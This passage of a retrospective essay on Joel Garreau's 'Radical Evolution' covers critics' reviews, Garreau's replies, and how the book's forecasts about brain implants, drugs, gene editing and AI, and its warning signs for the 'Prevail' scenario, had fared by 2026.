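The next chapter, "Transcend," is about what people might want to become if they could control their own evolution. In a phrase Thompson quotes, it adds "specificity, measurements and means" to the Prevail scenario. Much of it concerns transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Garreau asked him whether transcendence meant touching the face of God or becoming God. According to Bradley, Bostrom hoped people would reach "higher levels of moral excellence," which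 is close to the goal Lanier distrusted.

Bostrom also wrote the Scientific American review, in which he complained of blurred scenarios and did not mention that he appeared in the book. He teased Garreau for giving biographical sketches about as much space as opinions on human extinction. The sketches included the bulk of one man's beard and the length of another's pants. He was friendlier to the final chapter's proposal for new rituals, such as "a liturgy of life everlasting" for a person's first treatment to reverse aging. He asked "Why not indeed?" and added that the laboratories still had work to do.

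### Reporter or advocate?

The trade press liked the book. Kirkus Reviews (2005) called it "excellent scientific journalism," and Publishers Weekly recommended it to both science buffs and readers worried about the ethics. Skenazy found it "fascinating and disturbing" in *What's Weird and Wonderful?*, a review for The New York Sun.

Garreau's website has a page of praise for *Radical Evolution*, with short excerpts he chose from sources including The New York Times Book Review ("brilliant") and his own newspaper. Such excerpts can mislead. One from Bookreporter calls him an "underappreciated national treasure," but the full review, lower on the same page, adds that the book "doesn't quite meet the gold standard" of his earlier ones.

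Reviewers disagreed about whether Garreau was taking sides. Publishers Weekly called him "nonjudgmental," while Kirkus Reviews said he preferred Prevail. In *Radical Evolution, by Joel Garreau*, the science fiction writer Cambias accused him of unfairly favoring Prevail, a milder version of Heaven, by presenting it as the synthesis after a thesis and an antithesis. Bradley also placed Prevail "somewhere between Heaven and Hell," although Garreau arranges the three scenarios as a triangle. The order of the chapters encourages this reading, since readers who meet an optimist and then a pessimist will expect the third man's view to fall between theirs.

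Cambias also complained that personal details crowded out the arguments, singling out the pages on bars and breakfasts in New Mexico. Garreau's closing image of Prevail comes from that trip. It is a chili shop where customers from all over the world mark their homes on a map with pushpins. The shop is a good picture of a place that is both local and connected, but it is no reason to expect such places to last.

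Bradley's main criticism was that few of Garreau's sources did routine laboratory work, so few knew at first hand how long discoveries, clinical trials and approvals take. He also warned against thinking of genes as a computer program. When researchers disable a gene with a known, vital function in a mouse, they often see no defect, probably because other genes compensate. Disabling other genes causes changes that seem unrelated to their known function. He concluded that, with a few exceptions, altering one or a few genes would not be a safe or realistic way to enhance people in the foreseeable future. He expected human enhancement to come eventually, through gradual change. His argument supports Prevail's expectation of delays, but in his account the delays come from biology rather than human courage.

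### Can people still steer?

Thompson, a professor of religion, preferred Prevail to the other scenarios but thought Garreau was too hopeful about the people in it. He wanted chapters called "Flounder" and "Limit" as counterpoints to "Prevail" and "Transcend," because human decisions tend to be self-centered. He gave DARPA as an example, since much of the technology in the book came from a military agency with its own purposes. This is a fair challenge to the principle that ordinary people rise to the occasion, because sometimes they do not, and Garreau mostly tells stories in which they do.

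Neumann (2013), in *Objectifying Humans*, doubted that people can still steer technology. He drew on the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who used "technique" to mean the efficient method of any craft and believed that it had become independent of individuals. On this view, a hunter who sharpened obsidian supplied the technique himself, whereas modern technology changes its users. People who rely on a search engine learn to skim, more of them are diagnosed with attention deficit disorder, and drugs then adapt them to the technology. Neumann quotes the principle that technology does not have to determine history, but he answers, on Ellul's behalf, that people chose long ago to let it do so and can no longer turn back.

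This resembles Lanier's fear about the reservation line, but Lanier thought people could still refuse to adapt. Neumann offers no evidence that search engines caused the diagnoses. His claim that there is no way back is also hard to reconcile with the public's turn against nuclear power and genetically modified food, which Brown and Duguid had described.

### Garreau's reply

Bradley's and Thompson's essays appeared in the journal Zygon without a response from Garreau, but he did answer Charles Rubin, who had reviewed his book alongside three others in The New Atlantis. Rubin considered Garreau "a model of probity" compared with two of the other writers, but he grouped all four under a "rhetoric of extinction." He argued that such writers win sympathy with stories of disability, as Garreau does with Gina Goldblatt, and then move from treatment to enhancement. Yet treating an illness assumes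 a norm of health, and that norm could also justify refusing to go beyond it.

Rubin added that Garreau gave little attention to the possibility that success itself could be hellish. This is somewhat unfair, because the book includes Kass and Fukuyama.

In The New Atlantis' *Correspondence* (2006), Garreau replied that he was a reporter with no side in the debate. Heaven and Hell had struck him as simplistic "mirror images," so he had kept reporting until he found a third scenario. He challenged his critics to describe a future without these technologies that a fair-minded pragmatist would want to live in. Until they did, he wrote, quoting his own book, he would "light out for the Territory," as Huckleberry Finn plans to do at the end of Twain's novel.

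Rubin answered that Garreau was demanding one grand project to match another. In all three scenarios, including Prevail, human life changes fundamentally. Rubin preferred a world where living conditions improve but our descendants can still "make most of our mistakes."

Garreau's letter also repeats a passage from the book that is hard to reconcile with Prevail. In it, he says he has yet to find a persuasive argument that anything short of a cataclysm is likely to stop the advantages of the GRIN technologies worldwide. But effective worldwide resistance is the first warning sign on his list for Prevail. The two views are consistent only if people can halt particular technologies while the GRIN fields as a whole continue to advance.

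## How have the book's forecasts and warning signs held up?

The law-school scene in the prologue is the book's most detailed picture of a particular time. Garreau set it 15 years ahead, about 2020 for his first readers, and said the world could look like this "if some of the engineering currently being funded turns out to work." By 2020 almost none of that engineering had produced what the scene describes. By December 2026 some of it was helping patients, but it had not produced anyone like the enhanced students he imagined.

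### The law school of 2020

Most of the students' abilities match DARPA projects in the book's next chapter. Their total recall, for example, resembles a plan for a chip that would replace a damaged part of the brain and might later improve a healthy one. Alan Rudolph, who managed the project, told Garreau that "in the next year or two" they would know whether a chip could replace a lost circuit. More than 20 years later, Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026) described Michael Kahana and his colleagues as "closer than ever" to an AI-guided device for memory loss. Repairing a failing memory is a much more modest goal than enabling a law student to absorb books in minutes.

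The students also receive information wirelessly, straight into their heads. Brain implants have improved greatly since Belle, but mainly at sending signals out of the brain. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, the same region that Belle's probes recorded, and he can now move a cursor by thinking. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on Casey Harrell, whose implant turns his attempts to speak into words. He has produced two million words without researchers present, at 56 words a minute, and the device was 99% accurate in controlled tests. The implant is a huge gain for Harrell, but it would slow down a healthy student, since ordinary conversation runs at roughly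 150 words a minute.

Sending information into the brain is harder. Cochlear implants already did this for sound in 2005, but Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* still lists its trial of artificial vision as "upcoming," after a first implant in a blind cat. Rudolph's researchers were trying to send one marmoset's call into another's brain, but the students' "silent messaging" still has no counterpart.

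Few people have any implant of this kind. About 120 people in China have had one for more than a month, according to *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), from the Chinese trade site 科技区角. The same article reports that Neuralink had 21 trial participants as of January 2026 and its rival Synchron had 10 as of November 2025. In March 2026 China approved the first invasive device for sale, which reads brain signals and moves an air-powered glove so that people with spinal injuries can grasp things. Doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it by November. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns that study groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term monitoring is incomplete. This evidence is too weak for anyone to responsibly offer such surgery to healthy students.

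### The pain vaccine

The pain vaccine came closest to reaching the market. Garreau names its developer as Rinat Neuroscience, a California company with DARPA funding. Defense One's *Engineering Humans for War* (2015) separately reports that the program aimed to provide lasting relief after 10 to 30 seconds of agony. Rinat's pain drug was tanezumab, an antibody that blocks nerve growth factor, a protein involved in pain. Tanezumab is very probably the vaccine in the book, although The Antibody Society's database entry, *Tanezumab*, does not mention DARPA.

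Human trials began in May 2004. Pfizer acquired Rinat and later brought in Eli Lilly as a partner, and regulators twice held up the work over safety. In a late-stage trial on arthritis pain, the higher dose met all three main goals and the lower dose met two, but the companies sought approval for the lower dose. In March 2021, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 19 to 1 that the drug could help patients but that the risk of destroying their joints was too great. Pfizer and Lilly gave up on the drug that October.

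The idea is still under discussion, and Wangzhou and Price, in *Reinvigorating drug development around NGF signaling for pain*, consider another molecule in the same pathway as a possible target. But even if tanezumab had succeeded, it would have been a treatment for chronic pain, not something a healthy person would take before an injury.

### Sleep, bodies and long lives

No drug lets people go a week without sleep and keep their judgment, as the book's students do. Stimulants only postpone the need for sleep. People also can't stop a gash from bleeding by concentrating on it, a skill DARPA's researchers hoped to teach soldiers.

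The students' effortless physiques are a partial exception. Joe Bielitzki had said that his work on soldiers' metabolism would change the $40 billion weight-loss industry, but the change came from diabetes research instead. US regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and millions of people now take drugs of this type. These drugs mainly reduce appetite, and users tend to lose some muscle along with the fat, so they don't produce the "remarkably ripped" bodies the book forecast.

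Gene editing has also advanced as medicine. In *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease*, Musunuru and colleagues (2025) described a baby whose liver could not process protein safely. They designed an editor for his mutation within six months, and after treatment he could eat more protein on less medication. Garreau expected this kind of speed, but the therapy corrects one mutation in one child.

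The students talk casually about their "next lives." *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the world's longest-lived populations. The slowdown does not rule out a future treatment for aging, but no treatment has yet been shown to extend healthy people's lives by decades.

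### Computing pulls ahead

Of the four GRIN fields, information technology has clearly gone furthest, through AI. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. An OpenAI model reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Robotics is further behind but now benefits directly from AI. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported a humanoid robot that packed car parts on a production line with 96% success. Nanotechnology has produced useful drug carriers, including the fatty particles that took the gene editor to the baby's liver, but no robots that patrol the bloodstream.

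Garreau expected the four fields to speed one another up. To some extent they have, but medical treatments still have to be tested in people, which takes time. Faster computers may help researchers identify a drug sooner, but researchers could discover the joint damage from tanezumab only by giving it to people and observing the effects. Bradley made much the same objection in 2007, complaining that few of Garreau's sources knew how long trials take.

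AI also complicates Garreau's claim that technology was turning inward. In his scenario, students receive answers directly in their heads. In 2026 anyone with a phone can get a better answer from a language model without surgery. Much of the mental advantage he imagined therefore comes from technology outside the body, which the Naturals can use as easily as anyone else.

### The argument about software

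People in the book disagree about whether this could happen. Lanier told Garreau that software's failure to follow Moore's Law was "the most important factor in the future of technology." Programs collect old code and errors as they grow, so he expected that nanobots would crash before they could eat humanity. He joked that everyone on earth would end up working at a help desk.

Kurzweil answered Lanier with the example of his own company's speech-recognition software. In 1985 it cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words, and by about 2000 it cost $50 and recognized 100,000. The price per word had fallen 10,000-fold, halving roughly every 14 months. Yet his general estimate for software, a doubling every six years, would give less than a sixfold gain over the same period. Other critics of Lanier said that people would soon stop writing software line by line and would instead grow it with methods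 copied from nature.

Vinge said it would be a really bad sign for anyone expecting the Singularity soon if people were "still plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015." Large networks that learned from experience to coordinate difficult tasks would be an encouraging sign, he said.

People were still writing software by hand in 2015, which Vinge had named as a bad sign for the Singularity, and it did not arrive soon afterward. But this only ruled out an early date. Engineers grow language models much as Lanier's critics predicted, by training them on examples instead of writing out their rules. By 2026 these models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

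Lanier was wrong that software would hold computing back. He treated hardware and software as separate, but training an AI model turns extra computing power into more capable software. His point about bugs has held up better. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI (*PHP rushes out emergency patches*, The Next Web, 2026).

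AI can also help address the problem Lanier described. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Their proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so its size did not make it unreliable. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) described similar proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Most programs have no such guarantee, and a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

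Kurzweil was right that software would keep improving, but his steady doubling every six years describes the improvement poorly. That rate implies roughly an 11-fold gain between 2005 and 2026. No common unit exists for comparing a speech recognizer with a program that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the change looks more like a new kind of ability than an 11-fold increase in an old one.

### Deadlines that have not passed

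It is too early to judge the book's largest claims because their deadlines have not passed. Garreau's Hell scenario was to arrive within "25 years or so," which means about 2030. The Singularity scenario that Scientific American quotes puts greater-than-human intelligence "before 2030." The timeframe for the Heaven scenario is two generations.

The warning signs for these scenarios are less helpful. The sign for Hell, disasters destroying large parts of humanity at an accelerating pace, has not appeared. The sign for Heaven, common use of the phrase "The Singularity," had arguably appeared in Silicon Valley by 2015. Garreau wrote that year that faith in a Singularity had dominated predictions there for almost a decade, until fear of AI displaced it within a few months. Yet disease and poverty did not end in that decade.

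### Scoring the signs of Prevail

Garreau's nine signs for Prevail are easier to check. His rule against counting change that only moves elsewhere also excludes "mere rhetoric." By that standard, the record in December 2026 is mixed:

| Warning sign | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|
| Resistance has a real effect worldwide | No |
| The world slows or stops certain enhancement technologies | Largely, for heritable gene editing |
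| Researchers stop work they consider too dangerous | Yes, for mirror life |
| Researchers refuse funding for perilous topics | Little clear evidence |
| Researchers refuse funding from problematic organizations | In a few cases |
| "Inevitable" technologies arrive late | Yes for enhancement, no for AI |
| Moore's Law reaches physical limits | Partly |
| Software fails to keep pace | No |
| Society changes little as technology accelerates | Too early to tell |

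Heritable gene editing, which changes embryos in ways their descendants inherit, is the best example of restraint. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The remaining countries are a weakness under Garreau's rule, because a company can look for one that allows the work.

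Mirror life is the clearest case of scientists stopping themselves. The molecules of living things have a characteristic handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize such an organism, so it could spread unchecked. They called on researchers not to make one and on funders not to fund the work. Some of the group had previously hoped to create mirror life. Their position is very close to the relinquishment Joy wanted, and a mirror bacterium would be the kind of self-replicator he feared. They were also giving up fairly little, since nobody was yet making money from mirror bacteria and the group thought they were probably at least a decade away.

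AI is a harder test because money is already invested in it. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterward and called the company's culture "broken." Both put ethics ahead of their careers, but their departures did not stop the companies' work. A refusal by one company may also change little. After employees protested in 2018, Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, but other contractors continued the program.

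Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than most of his competitors in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed laws that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slightly slow the self-improvement that I. J. Good described in the 1960s. Under Garreau's rule, the plan is rhetoric until a government adopts it. A law that bound only American companies might also just move the Curve to Asia, which is Garreau's example of a change that does not count.

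The same problem applies to the votes against data centers in November 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reported CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. The votes are more than rhetoric because they have legal force, but developers can build in another county or country. Many opponents were worried about electricity bills and water, and may not have objected to AI itself.

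Global growth in computing power shows no sign of stopping. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. This doesn't measure Moore's Law, because buying twice as many identical chips also doubles computing power. The law itself has run into physical limits. Processor speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s because the chips grew too hot, and designers turned to many processors working in parallel. Money and new designs have kept computing power growing anyway, much as Kurzweil expected.

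The last sign, that society changes little while technology accelerates, has some support in studies of jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. These effects are modest compared with the jump in what AI can do, as Lanier would expect. But if culture lags behind technology, as Garreau also argued, the upheaval may simply not have started by 2026.

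### What the four men said later

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

Kurzweil and Joy, the book's spokesmen for Heaven and Hell, agreed on more than its structure suggests. In October 2005, within months of the book's publication, they wrote a joint article for The New York Times, *Recipe for Destruction*, which condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They wanted tighter control of such information, in line with Joy's calls for restraint, and a huge program to develop defenses against engineered viruses, as Kurzweil favored. Joy had by then joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which set up a $200 million fund for pandemic and biological defense in 2006.

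Garreau returned to the scenarios in an essay of September 24, 2015, for the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor. The version on the television host Bill O'Reilly's website is a repost of Garreau's essay, not another writer's use of the terms Heaven, Hell and Prevail. In *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, Garreau (2015) objects that technologists present Heaven and Hell as predictions rather than scenarios, and switch from one to the other because they see no alternative.

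The essay also revises Prevail. Garreau now hopes for a second curve, on which people's ability to organize themselves rises as fast as the challenges they face. He compares this to the printing press, which helped ordinary people create modern science and democracy without a central plan. His recent example is United Flight 93 on September 11, 2001, whose passengers learned of the other attacks by phone and fought back within about an hour. The revised scenario depends on connection accelerating, but Lanier had said of connection in the book, "I am not saying it's accelerating."

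As evidence for the second curve, Garreau cites eBay, Wikipedia and Twitter. He is unsure what Twitter is useful for, but is interested in it as a way to unsettle Middle Eastern dictators. Lanier came to think that such services were doing great harm. In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), he argued that they make money by modifying their users' behavior. He also argued that they destroy empathy, because each person sees a personalized feed, so people no longer know what others have seen and find it harder to understand why others think as they do.

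That is a serious problem for Lanier's version of Prevail, because he measured success by whether people understand one another. The number of links between people has risen steeply since 2005, but by his measure a large part of the ramp of connection may have gone down. He has been more hopeful about AI in one respect. *There Is No A.I.* (2023) proposes treating language models as a form of collaboration among the people whose writing they draw on, and crediting those people.

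### Heaven or Hell in 2026

The two futures that Garreau called simplistic are still commonly paired. Vance introduces Arbaugh as the harbinger of a way of life that can feel "glorious, unnerving, or both." Both futures also appear within a single company. In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic (2026) found that 91% of the employees who answered a survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A month earlier, the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

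Brown and Duguid described this framing four years before Garreau's book, and he took his own Heaven and Hell scenarios from Kurzweil and Joy. The evidence of the book's own reach is more modest. Bassett reported that in 2016 Garreau was still giving a "Radical Evolution" seminar to an Army audience at Rock Island Arsenal, where he demonstrated how a laser marks a tank for attack.
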